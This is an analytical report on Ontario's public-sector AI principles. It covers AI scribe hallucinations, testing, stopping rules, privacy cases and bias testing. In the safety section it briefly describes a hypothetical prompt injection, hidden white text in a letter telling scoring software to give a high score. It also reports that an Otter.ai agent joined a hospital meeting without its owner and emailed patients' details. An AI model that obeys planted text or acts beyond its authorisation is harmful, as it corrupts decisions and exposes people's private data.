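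Their argument is persuasive, because a family doctor has neither the time nor the means to test 20 products. The approved list was supposed to spare doctors that testing. Supply Ontario's *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025), the notice that launched the list, told clinicians that the products "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy". A doctor who read that would reasonably assume that someone had checked the products against those requirements.

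Supply Ontario has since agreed to most of the auditor's procurement recommendations. It will require bias test results in future AI purchases, and its current scribe contracts call for an outside security audit report every year. It promised only to "consider" live demonstrations.

### The government's defence

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed the findings on the day the report came out. He said the hallucinations had arisen during the province's review of the products and "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. He also said that practitioners always review the notes and that scribes save doctors five to seven hours a week. In CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing*, he stressed that doctors make the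 final decisions on prescriptions.

The errors came from a test before deployment, which is meant to predict how the products will perform in use. The province approved the products that made them, and the auditor describes no second test that would show whether the vendors had fixed the errors.

The claim about review needs more support than the minister gave it. OntarioMD tells doctors in its guidelines to check each note, but the province did not require the software to make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario says it will look into whether future purchases can include such a step. How well people catch an AI system's errors falls under the principle on accountability. For validity, it matters that Ontario tested only the draft, because a test of the draft measures something different from a test of the note the doctor signs.

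*Double Checking Doctor Notes*, an article by the law firm Gluckstein, reports that officials have also said they know of no patient harm linked to the AI scribes that roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians use. This is weak reassurance, because if a note leaves out a patient's depression and the patient gets worse, few people would think to blame the scribe.

Will Falk, a health consultant, raised a better objection in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He pointed out that the test involved products from 2024, that newer and better ones have appeared, and that the report doesn't cover current use. He is right about what the report covers, but that doesn't show whether newer scribes have solved the problem. There is now some evidence on that question.

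### What two recordings can show

Two recordings of staged consultations are enough to expose a serious fault. If a product names the wrong drug in either one, the buyer has good reason to investigate before approving it. Giving every vendor the same recordings also makes the comparison fair. But the vendors worked unobserved and could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note, so the results may make the products look better than they are.

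Two recordings are too few to measure how often a product fails. A scribe that made a serious error in half of all visits would still have a one-in-four chance of getting through both recordings without one. To be 95 percent confident that a scribe gets the drug wrong in fewer than one visit in a hundred, a buyer would need to test it on about 300 varied consultations and find no such errors. Two recordings also provide almost no evidence about reliability over time or robustness across accents, specialties and noisy rooms.

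Nine of the 20 products (45 percent) included fabricated information in at least one of their two notes, but the share of notes with fabrications could be lower. If all the products were equally prone to fabrication, it would be about one note in four, though this estimate is very rough because there were so few notes.

### Evidence from 2026

Studies of far more notes also find errors, but they differ on how serious most of the errors are. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examined real visits at a Californian health system in the summer of 2024. Physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found omissions in 18 percent and hallucinations in 11.5 percent. They rated most of the errors mild to moderate, but 5.3 percent of the notes had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians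 had volunteered to try the scribe and were judging notes from their own visits, so another group might well have found different rates.

Newer AI scribes still make errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and got 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3 percent of the notes. Doctors checked samples of the surviving errors and judged nearly all of them to be real. The study graded most of the surviving errors as ones that could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety, though its filters had already removed many minor errors.

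Some of those errors resemble Ontario's. One note halved a dose of paracetamol, and another replaced the patient's ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two products described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. The scribes had no access to patient records, which may have led them to invent names and dates that a clinic's system would have supplied. Excluding the invented names and dates lowers the rate to 24.8 percent.

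The same study shows why it matters that the Principles name no standard. Fox and colleagues had one AI model review the same suspected errors in 115 of the notes twice, with different instructions. The model flagged 27.8 percent of the notes when told to reject any error it could defensibly reject, and 96.5 percent when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. A vendor and a hospital could therefore look at the same notes and honestly report very different failure rates. A claim that a scribe passed independent testing means little unless it includes what counted as an error.

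It is also unclear what a scribe has to be compared with, since doctors make mistakes in their own notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports another comparison, in which the AI notes were consistently worse, especially in thoroughness, organization and usefulness. No scribe or doctor would meet a standard of perfection, and scribes seem to fall short of a careful doctor with enough time. They might do better against a tired doctor finishing the day's notes late at night, but these studies did not test that.

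The benefits are real, though smaller than the minister suggested. Canada Health Infoway (2026), a federally funded body, released an independent evaluation of its national scribe program, in which 12,019 primary care clinicians had enrolled. Those who answered the surveys reported saving about two hours a week after six months, and most also felt less mental strain. *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors*, from the College of Family Physicians of Canada, gives the minister's figure some support by citing a survey of physicians that found savings of five hours a week. A review of charts in some Ontario practices found that the completeness of notes rose from 92.9 to 95.5 percent. More complete notes have fewer omissions, but they can still describe an examination that never took place.

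Even a low error rate matters when scribes are used at scale. By February 2026, clinicians in the program were using them in more than 1.2 million visits a month. If the Californian rate of serious errors applied, about 65,000 drafts a month would contain one before review. The products and patients differ, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why most notes being fine is weak evidence that a scribe is safe. Some critics want more than better testing. *Patients should say no to AI "scribes" in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) urges patients to refuse scribes.

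### Testing again after launch

Falk's point that the products keep changing also supports the second half of the principle, regular assessment during use. An update can fix old errors and introduce new ones. A clinic may not know that its scribe has changed. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they tested.

A clinic could watch for problems with little effort by tracking how much doctors edit the drafts. In California, doctors changed a median of 9 percent of the words. If a clinic's own figure jumped after an update, the new version might be worse. A drop is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the notes are better or that doctors are checking them less carefully. Occasionally comparing notes with recordings would help tell which, if patients had agreed and the clinic could lawfully keep the recordings.

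So far, Ontario has done more to set up repeat checks of security than of accuracy. Its scribe contracts require a new security audit report every year, but neither the auditor's recommendations nor Supply Ontario's replies include a yearly retest of the notes' accuracy.

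## Safe: preventing harm and deciding when to switch a system off

The safety principle covers harm from any cause and when an institution should turn a system off. A system can do harm even when it works exactly as its maker intended. For example, a snack machine that photographs customers to guess their age and sex may break privacy law without malfunctioning.

### What counts as harm

The IPC and OHRC first address harm that infringes human rights, including the rights to privacy and non-discrimination. They also ask institutions to monitor AI systems for effects on human life, physical and mental health, economic security and the environment.

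These two sentences don't quite match. Suppose a fault in the city's rent-subsidy tool delays every family's payment by a month. The families go without money they need, but it is hard to name a human right the city has infringed, so the opening sentence might not cover them. IPC and OHRC support the wider reading in their letter to the head of the civil service, where they describe safety as a broad responsibility to prevent various types of harm. They contrast this with the Directive, which treats safety mainly as protecting data.

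The environmental item is the hardest to apply. A school board that pays for a chatbot cannot tell how much electricity the chatbot uses unless the vendor reports it, and the two bodies don't explain what the board should do with the figure.

### Monitoring, attacks and new uses

Institutions should keep checking that a system can "withstand unexpected events or deliberate efforts that cause harm". For the rent-subsidy tool, an unexpected event could be a flood that leaves hundreds of people applying without the usual papers. A deliberate effort could involve an applicant hiding a line of white text in an uploaded letter to instruct the software to give a high score. Testing the tool only on ordinary applications would not reveal either weakness.

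Scassa points out that cyber security and the safeguards for privacy and human rights must be demonstrable. A vendor's assurance would not be enough. On that reading, the 11 approved scribe vendors that submitted no outside security audit would not have met this requirement.

Any new use of a system calls for its own comprehensive assessment, because the same software can cause different harms when used for another purpose. A low score on the city's subsidy system puts a family at the back of the queue. If the city began using those scores to choose which tenants to investigate for fraud, a low score would lead to an investigation.

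The Principles don't define "new use." Moving a tool from rent subsidies to child care subsidies surely counts, but adding a second neighbourhood might not. A software update isn't a new use in the ordinary sense, so an institution that reassessed only new uses would miss one of the most common ways tools change. The regular testing required under "valid and reliable" has to cover updates instead.

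### The stopping rule

No single passage contains the whole rule. Its parts are spread over three places in the document:

| Question | Answer | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| When should a system stop? | When it becomes unsafe | Safe |
| | When it produces unsafe outputs, or stops being valid or reliable | Accountable |
| | When it routinely produces unexpected outputs and nobody can correct it | Life cycle |
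| For how long? | Temporarily or permanently | Safe |
| Who decides? | A person or persons whom the institution has designated | Accountable |
| What about the people affected? | The institution reviews any negative impacts on individuals and groups | Safe |
| What does the institution keep? | The system, its data and its past outputs, as the law requires | Life cycle |

Under the accountability principle, a loss of accuracy is enough to pause a system, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The trigger in the life cycle passage leads to permanent removal, on the assumption that someone has already tried and failed to correct the system. The sensible way to combine the two is to pause when in doubt, attempt a repair, and remove the system if the repair fails. But the two bodies never set out that order, and an institution could go straight to removal.

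The principles also don't explain when a paused system may return to use. Since a system should pass an assessment before deployment, it should presumably pass another before anyone switches it back on.

The records are meant to explain past decisions and to help work out what went wrong and whom it affected. A list of old scores would not be enough for either purpose, because nobody can explain a score without knowing which version of the model produced it. If the model ran on the vendor's servers, the city may never have had a copy to keep. The IPC and OHRC do not name a statute or a retention period for the records.

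### A benefits tool after an update

Suppose the rent-subsidy tool gives a low score to 600 applications a month, and caseworkers refuse most of those after a quick look. As a check, staff fully review a random 100 of the 600. For a year, about 3 in every 100 turn out to qualify, and then the vendor updates the model.

1. **Detection.** In each of the next two months, 9 of the 100 qualify. If the true rate were still 3 percent, chance would produce a result that high less than once in 200 months. The tool is probably underrating about 54 qualifying families a month, up from 18.
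2. **Decision.** The city has designated its director of housing benefits to make the call. She doesn't need proof that a family lost its home, because the tool no longer performs as it did in testing. Had the city set a limit in advance of, say, 6 in 100, she would have acted after the first month.
3. **Pause.** She switches the scores off, and caseworkers read applications in order of arrival. Going back to the old version would be another option, if the vendor still offers it.
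4. **Repair or removal.** The vendor finds that the new version treats a blank "employer" field as a sign of an incomplete form, which lowers the scores of people in casual work. It corrects the fault, and the city tests the tool again, partly on the applications it got wrong. If the vendor could not find the cause, the city would decommission the tool.
5. **Review of harm.** Over two months, 1,200 applications got low scores, and staff have fully reviewed only 200. About 90 of the other 1,000 probably qualified, but nobody knows which, so staff have to read all 1,000. The Principles ask for this review but don't promise back payments, which would depend on the rules of the subsidy.
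6. **Records.** The city keeps the scores, the version numbers, the results of the monthly checks and the director's reasons.

This depends on the random check. Without it, the city would see only its refusals and would rarely learn when a low score was wrong, because most families with low scores would never come back to prove it.

### Thresholds, fallbacks and vendors

The principles set no threshold for "unsafe", which is a serious gap. Read literally, a duty to stop any system that "produces unsafe outputs" would require institutions to shut down nearly every AI scribe, since even in the Californian study about one draft in 20 had an error that could cause serious harm. The phrase must therefore mean unsafe outputs above some level of frequency or severity, and each institution has to choose that level, as it does for accuracy.

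Comparing the tool's errors with those caseworkers make on their own can help the city decide whether to switch it off. If caseworkers alone wrongly set aside 5 qualifying families in every 100, the tool's 9 is a good reason to stop using it. If they wrongly set aside 12, switching the tool off would hurt more families than it helped. The city can make this comparison only if it measured caseworkers' errors, ideally before the tool changed how they work.

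The city may also come to depend on the tool. After two years it may have fewer caseworkers, and without the scores a decision that took two weeks could take six. Families would wait longer for rent money, and economic security is one of the things monitoring is supposed to support. The stopping rule includes no fallback. If checks show that the high scores are still sound, the director might manage a partial pause, in which staff ignore low scores but still use high ones to approve families quickly. Otherwise the city needs a plan for working without the tool, which it should write before launch.

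The designated person can tell her staff to ignore the scores, which stops most of the harm. But because the vendor controls the model, she needs its cooperation to restore last month's version or find out what changed. So the city would want a contract that requires notice of updates, lets it return to an earlier version, and gives it the records even after the contract ends.

### Two tools that institutions had to stop

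Both of the following cases predate the Principles, but each tests part of the stopping rule.

In December 2023 a contractor installed 29 "smart" snack machines at the University of Waterloo. Two months later, one displayed an error message naming a facial recognition program, and students complained to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC). The university disabled the software that month and removed all the machines in March, according to the IPC's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025). The machines had been detecting faces and estimating people's age and gender. The vendors said they stored no pictures, and the investigator found no evidence that they had kept any after processing. But he found that even holding an identifiable face in memory for milliseconds counted as collecting personal information, that selling snacks did not require it, and that the university had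 given no notice.

The machines were easy to switch off because nobody depended on them, but the university didn't know what it had bought. It had hired a contractor, which got the machines from a second company. That company had contracted with a third to make them, and the face detection software came from a fourth. The contractor seems not to have known about the software either. During the investigation, the university named the wrong software company, and the IPC had to reissue its report.

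An assessment would probably have caught the problem. The university had a risk questionnaire that asked about technology "with surveillance capabilities", but staff skipped it because they thought the machines would collect only payment data. The contractor's bid had mentioned new "intelligent" machines and included a brochure that called for placing them where many people pass or linger.

The university also argued that the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) had no need to investigate, since the machines and the data were gone. The IPC investigated anyway because it wanted assurance that the vendors had deleted the data and that the same thing would not happen again. This fits the later principle that an institution should review the harm even after it has turned a system off. The deletion fits less well with the advice on keeping records. The manufacturer said it had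 permanently deleted everything, including the data generated from the faces. That protects the people whose faces the machines captured, but makes it harder to find out how many there were. The phrase "as lawfully required" presumably leaves room for deleting data that an institution should never have collected, though the Principles don't address the conflict.

The second case involved an AI scribe that a hospital had never approved. In September 2024 the transcription tool Otter.ai joined an online meeting at which doctors discussed liver patients. It recorded the meeting and emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to 65 people. The account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023 but still had the meeting in his personal calendar. Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the doctor's AI agent attended the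 meeting without him.

The recording included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation, asked everyone on the list to delete the email, blocked such tools on its network and notified the patients or, where it could, their estates. It told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond.

The hospital could block the tool from its meetings but could not turn it off, because the account belonged to someone else. Blocking the tool also did not recover the transcript. An analyst for the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario wrote in *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) that the hospital, as custodian of the patients' information, should have sent Otter.ai its own deletion request. She also recommended that hosts of such meetings admit each participant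 manually.

The stopping rule assumes that an institution chose its AI system and knows it is running. When staff or former staff bring in tools themselves, no designated person is watching the outputs, so the hospital first needs a way to detect the tools.

### Whether a system can reveal its own errors

At Waterloo, the warning came from a crash. The Principles set a higher standard, under which safe systems "must also make evident when they are producing unexpected outputs". This is probably the safety principle's hardest technical requirement, because a system that could detect its errors could often avoid them, and the worst errors tend to look normal, like the "no masses found" that the scribes invented.

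For language models, one measurable part of this ability is whether a model declines to answer when it does not have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in fields including health and law. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent means about 24 wrong answers, and a rate of 4 percent means about two.

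Both rates belong to leading models of late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the test, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. Astra ranked second for correct answers, so a hospital that compared only accuracy could easily choose a model that rarely signals when it is guessing. Models with low rates may also be hard to obtain. In late October, Google was still offering Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

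A new model version can also be worse than the old one in some respects. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on one coding test, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. A user who sees only the new version's answer may not notice what is missing.

Vendors' own figures are a poor substitute for testing by the buyer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had improved some of Astra's published evaluation figures and kept changing others after the launch. A school board that chose a model based on its launch figures would need to keep a copy of those figures, or it might be unable to show what it had relied on.

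The hallucination rate covers factual recall, so it doesn't show how often a scribe invents part of a consultation. It also has little bearing on the rent-subsidy tool, which scores every application and has no way to decline. Its designers would have to add a way, for example by sending any application unlike those in the training data straight to a caseworker. That wouldn't catch errors on applications that resemble the training data, so the city would still need its monthly random check.

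## Privacy protective: limits on personal information

The city needs the right to use the personal information in rent-subsidy applications before it can score them. The privacy principle covers that right, how much personal information a system may use, and what say people have when software helps decide their case.

### Privacy by design

The IPC and OHRC want institutions to follow a "privacy-by-design approach", building privacy safeguards into a system from the start instead of adding them after a complaint. The idea comes largely from Ontario. Ann Cavoukian, the province's privacy commissioner from 1997 to 2014, developed it and set out seven principles, including that the most private setting should be the default. In 2010 an international assembly of privacy commissioners endorsed the idea. Cavoukian writes in *Privacy by Design* that the assembly also invited regulators to work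 the principles into policy and law. The European Union later wrote the approach into its data protection law.

Cavoukian also found that privacy by design has limits. She advised Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, on a planned neighbourhood on Toronto's waterfront that would be full of sensors, and she wanted every sensor to remove identifying details as it collected data. In October 2018 the company told her it could not force outside firms to do this, and she resigned. An institution that buys AI through a chain of suppliers faces a similar problem, because it can design privacy into only the parts it controls and depends on contracts for the rest.

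### Legal authority and minimization

Ontario's public bodies may collect personal information only if a statute expressly authorizes it, they will use it for law enforcement, or they need it to properly administer a lawful activity. For most AI systems, they would have to rely on the last ground. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024) explains the test for that ground, which Ontario's Court of Appeal set in *Cash Converters* in 2007. The public body has to show that each item or class of information is necessary. Information that is "merely helpful" fails the test, and if the public body can achieve its purpose another way, it must do so.

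The Principles contain a similar rule, called minimization, which limits an institution to the personal information its purpose requires. The city needs a family's income, rent and size because the subsidy rules depend on them. Suppose the vendor finds that knowing the model of phone an applicant used makes the scores one percent more accurate. Minimization would still exclude that information, because the city can run a rent subsidy without it.

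Machine learning gives designers a reason to collect more personal information, since almost any extra detail may improve a prediction slightly and nobody knows by how much until they try it. One way to check whether a field is needed is to remove it and retest the model. If the scores barely change, the city has a weak case for collecting that field. The city must collect some data to learn which fields it doesn't need, which is a good reason to run such tests on a small pilot.

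### De-identification and synthetic data

The IPC and OHRC suggest two ways to use less personal information. The first, de-identification, means altering a dataset so that it no longer identifies particular people. It rarely removes all risk. According to the law firm BLG (2025), the IPC's October 2025 guidelines aim for data that neither identify anyone nor carry an unacceptable risk of re-identification. The guidelines set out a 12-step process, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Ontario releases updated deidentification guidelines*.

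Suppose the city wants to give its vendor 10,000 old subsidy files to train a model.

1. It removes names, street addresses and account numbers, which identify people directly.
2. It looks for details that identify people indirectly, such as birth dates, postal codes and household sizes. If one file describes the only family of nine in its postal code, a neighbour would know whose it is.
3. It makes those details vaguer, for example by replacing birth dates with ten-year bands, until every file matches at least nine others. A neighbour who knows all these details about a family then has at most a one-in-ten chance of picking the right file.

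This method, called k-anonymity (here with k equal to 10), can fail even when the city applies it correctly. If the city refused all ten matching families, the neighbour learns that this family was refused, even without knowing which file is theirs.

Rapports minoritaires' *Analyse critique de De identification Guidelines for structured data* (2026) points out that the method also works badly when the same people appear several times in a dataset. A family that applies every year leaves a record of changing incomes that few others share. The critique treats the IPC's omission of differential privacy as a shortcoming, though it acknowledges that the technique would have been harder to teach. Differential privacy adds measured random noise so that results barely change whether or not any one person is included. The noise also distorts figures, most of all for small groups.

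Proper de-identification matters because the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario considers that a de-identified dataset no longer contains personal information, so the privacy rules in the two public-sector acts stop applying to it. But a dataset that was safe when the city released it may not stay safe. FPT Privacy Regulators' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026) warns that AI systems can re-identify people by combining de-identified data with other information. The city would therefore need to repeat its risk assessment from time to time, and it could do little about copies it had already released.

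The other suggestion is synthetic data, or artificial records. A program learns the patterns in real files, such as how rent rises with household size, and generates invented families that follow them. In theory, no record belongs to a real person, but if the real files include only one family of nine, the program may reproduce that family almost exactly. Designers can prevent this by smoothing out rare cases, but then the data reveal little about unusual families, whom the tool may already serve badly. Synthetic data also copy any mistakes in the caseworkers' past decisions, and generating them still requires legal authority to use the real files.

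### Notice, access and correction

When an Ontario public body collects personal information, it generally has to tell people its legal authority, its main purpose and who can answer questions about the collection. IPC and OHRC also want people to be told whether and when an institution uses their information to develop, refine or operate an AI system. Because this includes refining a system, a city that told applicants about its scoring tool at launch would have to add to the notice before the vendor retrained the model on their files.

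People should also be able, "where appropriate", to see and correct their information, including what an AI system has generated about them. If the city recorded a family's monthly income as $5,200 instead of $2,500, it can easily fix the number and run the score again. The score itself is harder to correct because it is an estimate, and the family may have no fact to replace it with. The most useful version of this right would probably let the family see the score and its inputs, have errors fixed, and record its disagreement for the next caseworker.

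### AI exam monitoring at McMaster University

The IPC's most detailed discussion of these duties in an AI case came two years before the Principles and concerned exam software at McMaster University in Hamilton. The university began using two Respondus programs in 2020, when the pandemic closed its exam halls. LockDown Browser stops students from searching the internet or opening other files during an online exam. Respondus Monitor films them through their webcams, and its AI analyses their facial expressions, posture, gaze and speech for signs of cheating. Instructors receive a list of flagged moments but need permission from the university's academic integrity office to see a recording. McMaster told the IPC that it had reviewed recordings in two investigations since 2020 and both students faced misconduct charges.

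A student complained in January 2021 but didn't want the IPC to give the university their name, so the IPC opened its own investigation. Kosseim published her findings in February 2024.

She accepted that McMaster could collect the information. The university has the power to hold exams, which includes supervising them online, and she found that Monitor collected only what it needed to function. That second finding is open to question because it judges necessity by what the tool needs, and every monitoring tool needs the data it was designed to analyse. The same reasoning would also allow a more intrusive product.

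*Cash Converters* also requires an institution to use an alternative if one exists. McMaster had one for students with disabilities, 34 of whom were supervised by a person on Zoom in 2020–21 and 32 the following year. Offering this to every student would have been costly. The investigator in the Waterloo snack machine case applied a stricter version of the test by asking whether selling snacks required face detection. Kosseim herself seemed uneasy, limiting her finding to "current law" and rejecting McMaster's argument that it could choose proctored online exams "irrespective of necessity".

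She found three breaches:

- **Notice.** Students had to search several web pages to find out everything the university would do with their information.
- **Reuse by the vendor.** Respondus used samples of the recordings to improve its product and could share them with researchers it had hired. Students would not reasonably have expected this, and nobody had asked for their consent.
- **The contract.** McMaster had not produced a separate agreement for Monitor, so the company's standard online terms applied. They treated the recordings as de-identified once Respondus had removed the names.

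Kosseim rejected that last idea, because a video of someone's face is personal information even without a name attached. Respondus evidently did not need the recordings, since it had stated publicly that it used no data from the European Union or California for research or product improvement.

She recommended that McMaster get a written promise from Respondus to stop the reuse unless students consented, and suspend Monitor if Respondus did not promptly agree. She also recommended that Respondus delete the university's data at least once a year. Her other recommendations went beyond existing law. She advised McMaster to assess the algorithm's likely effects, consult students, let any student choose an in-person exam, and offer an informal way to challenge a flag before formal proceedings begin. She also said students who successfully explained a flag should be able to have it removed, along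 with any conclusions based on it, which is a more concrete form of correction than anything in the Principles.

McMaster stopped using Monitor on 1 May 2025 but kept LockDown Browser for instructors who request it, according to the MacPherson Institute's *Respondus*. The notice gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the investigation led to the change. Another Ontario institution, Seneca Polytechnic, endorses Monitor "for limited purposes only", such as when an accredited program requires a supervised exam, according to its *Important Respondus Notice*.

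### When people can ask for a human

The Principles include the opt-out that Kosseim had recommended to McMaster. If an automated decision process is high-risk and can materially affect someone's well-being, that person should be able to opt out and have a human decide instead. If the process is not high-risk, people should have at least a right of review.

A review comes after the decision, when the applicant has already lost something and has to ask for it back. People can opt out before the decision, so the institution has to tell them about the software early enough for them to refuse it. The document does not specify who conducts a review, but presumably a person has to, since running the same application through the same model again would be pointless.

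The IPC and OHRC do not define "high risk". An endnote refers readers to their impact assessments, so each institution has to classify its own systems. Three examples show how much discretion this gives institutions.

Software might check whether an applicant for a parking permit lives on the street it covers and has paid their fines. A wrong refusal would cause some inconvenience and perhaps a ticket, so a right of review seems enough. But if the applicant is a disabled driver who needs to park near a dialysis clinic, the same error could keep them from treatment. The risk depends on who is applying as well as on the type of decision.

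A university might use software to rank 20,000 applicants and admit the top 4,000. Losing a place can change someone's career, though most applicants have also applied elsewhere. If this use counts as high-risk, the opt-out creates a fairness problem, because the university would have to compare files read by a person with thousands scored by software, and applicants might choose whichever method they thought more generous. The university could reduce the problem by having staff also read a sample of the software-scored files and check that the two methods admit similar students.

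Wrongly refusing welfare can leave a family without money for food, so the decision is high-risk on any sensible reading. An opt-out must give applicants a real choice. If the software answers in two days and a caseworker takes six weeks, few families that need money now can wait for the caseworker. A fair opt-out would need a time limit for the human review, or interim payments while the family waits. What people can refuse should also have limits. If the software looks for fraudulent claims, dishonest applicants have the strongest reason to opt out, so the city would have to make the human review just as thorough.

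It is also unclear what counts as an "automated decision process". In the rent-subsidy case, the software recommends and a caseworker decides, so the city could argue that the rule doesn't apply. That would be a poor reading if caseworkers refuse most low-scoring applications after a quick look. The two levels also leave a smaller gap between them. A tool that selects which neighbourhoods the police patrol could be high-risk without materially affecting any one person's well-being. Read literally, the rule gives the residents neither a review nor an opt-out.

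### Four conflicts the document admits

In another endnote, the IPC and OHRC acknowledge that AI makes the ideas behind privacy law harder to apply. The first is minimization, because AI systems routinely need large and varied datasets to work well. A city could sometimes use less data by choosing a simpler model. Ten rules based on income and rent may predict eligibility nearly as well as a model with 300 inputs, and staff can explain the rules.

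Purpose is another limit. Privacy law generally restricts the use of personal information to the purpose for which it was collected, while developers like to reuse old data for training. A family that applied for help with rent in 2021 did not expect its information to train software used to assess other families in 2026. The city could ask for consent or argue that training is a consistent purpose, but the McMaster decision suggests that the consistent-purpose argument would fail if the vendor is the main beneficiary.

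The city can erase a family's file once it no longer needs it, but this doesn't remove the file's effect on a model already trained on it. That effect is usually a tiny adjustment to a general pattern, though some models memorize unusual records and can reproduce parts of them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the file, which is practical for a small scoring tool but very expensive for a large language model. For large models, the only realistic protection is to keep personal information out of the training data.

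The last conflict is re-identification, which undermines one of the methods the Principles recommend for the first problem. The endnote describes all four conflicts accurately but doesn't say which consideration should take priority. The main text simply tells institutions to comply with privacy law, even though the endnote explains why that law fits AI badly.

### Testing for bias without collecting too much

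The Principles do not mention a fifth conflict, between correcting bias and minimizing personal information. Within the privacy principle itself, IPC and OHRC say they want institutions to correct bias in their systems. But testing for bias may require sensitive information that minimization would normally keep out, as with disabled applicants for the rent subsidy.

Ontarians will use the government's face-verification service to prove their identity online, by taking a live video that software compares with their documents. The vendor tested it in 2022 on 214 people, a group the vendor described as "too small" in its own report, according to the Auditor General of Ontario. A 2023 test of whether the software could detect fakes covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

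If a minority makes up 4 percent of the population, a representative group of 214 would include about nine of its members. If the software wrongly rejected one in ten people from that minority, the test would still have a 39 percent chance of recording no rejections among those nine. To measure the problem properly, the ministry would need videos of hundreds more people from the minority and a record of who belonged to it. Good evidence about bias therefore requires more sensitive data, especially from the smallest groups.

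The health resolution by Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators contains the same conflict. In a single list, the regulators tell developers to apply data minimization and to make sure that training data are "accurate, representative, and complete".

There are several possible ways out:

- **Count the test as part of the purpose.** The city's purpose is to run a subsidy lawfully, and it cannot do that if its tool discriminates. On this view, the information needed for a bias test is necessary, and minimization only limits how much the city collects and how long it keeps it. The argument is sound, but the law on it is not settled.
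- **Ask volunteers.** A few thousand applicants could agree to answer extra questions. Consent is not one of the three grounds for collection, so the city would still need to show necessity. Volunteers may also differ from everyone else, particularly if people who distrust the city decline.
- **Keep the data apart.** An outside body, such as a university research group, could hold the sensitive answers, match them to the scores and give the city only the error rates for each group. Caseworkers would never see who had said what.
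- **Estimate.** An analyst could guess at applicants' backgrounds from census figures for their neighbourhoods. This avoids asking anybody, but it is imprecise, and it creates a new inference about each person that they might want to see or correct.

The strongest option is probably to combine the first and third. The city would treat the test as necessary, collect answers from a sample instead of everybody, store them where no decision maker can access them, and delete them on a fixed date. Synthetic data would be a weak substitute because an invented group can only reflect what the designers already know about the real one.

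### Security and civil servants' use of public chatbots

The privacy principle ends with security, which means protecting personal information from unauthorized access or misuse throughout a system's life. An employee can send information out by pasting a family's file into a free chatbot for a summary, although institutions usually think of the risk as outsiders breaking in.

The Auditor General of Ontario examined how civil servants used AI websites on government devices between April and August 2025:

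| What the auditor counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Staff who visited AI-related websites | 12,000 of about 55,000 |
| AI-related websites they visited | About 400 |
| Sites with a security score of 5 or less out of 10 | 244, or about 60% |
| Share of chatbot and similar use on the one approved tool, Microsoft Copilot Chat | 6% |
| Staff who had completed the course on responsible AI use | 1,800, or 3% |

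The scores come from Microsoft Defender, a security program that rates how likely a site is to expose data. The course had been available since January 2024, but it was voluntary. Staff could also lose some of Copilot's protections without noticing if they opened it in a browser such as Chrome without logging into their government account.

These figures show that the government had exposed itself to a serious risk, but not that anyone leaked personal information. The ministry could see which sites people visited and how much data they sent, but it had no controls to detect personal or sensitive information in what they uploaded. Some coverage missed this distinction. HRD's *Ontario's AI wake-up call* reported that thousands of civil servants had been "uploading sensitive data", though the auditor did not find this.

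The 60 percent figure is also easy to misread because it counts websites, not visits. Staff may have opened many of the 244 low-scoring sites only once and done nearly all their work on a few better-known ones, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

Still, the absence of a known leak is not very reassuring, because nobody was in a position to notice one. A leak would also be hard to undo. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *About generative AI tools* warns users that they may be unable to retrieve or delete what they have typed into a chatbot, and that the company may share it without their knowledge. Deletion is also a problem if the company trains a model on that information.

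The ministry was slow to block at least one AI website. The federal and British Columbia governments blocked the site in February 2025 over privacy and security concerns. Ontario warned its staff about it that month but did not block it until March.

The ministry says it has blocked high-risk AI sites since the audit and that about 23,000 employees now use Copilot each month. The auditor has not verified either statement, and the Copilot figure doesn't show how many of those employees have stopped using other chatbots. Crawford, the minister, said IT staff would speak to anyone they found using unapproved sites, CP24 reported.

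Moving everyone to Copilot would reduce the risk, because the government's agreement with Microsoft keeps the data in Canada and bars other organizations from seeing it. But a contract cannot override a foreign law that binds the supplier. McGrath, in *Should the province feed your personal information to an AI chatbot?*, notes that Microsoft has acknowledged to the European Union that American law may compel it to hand over records on its servers.

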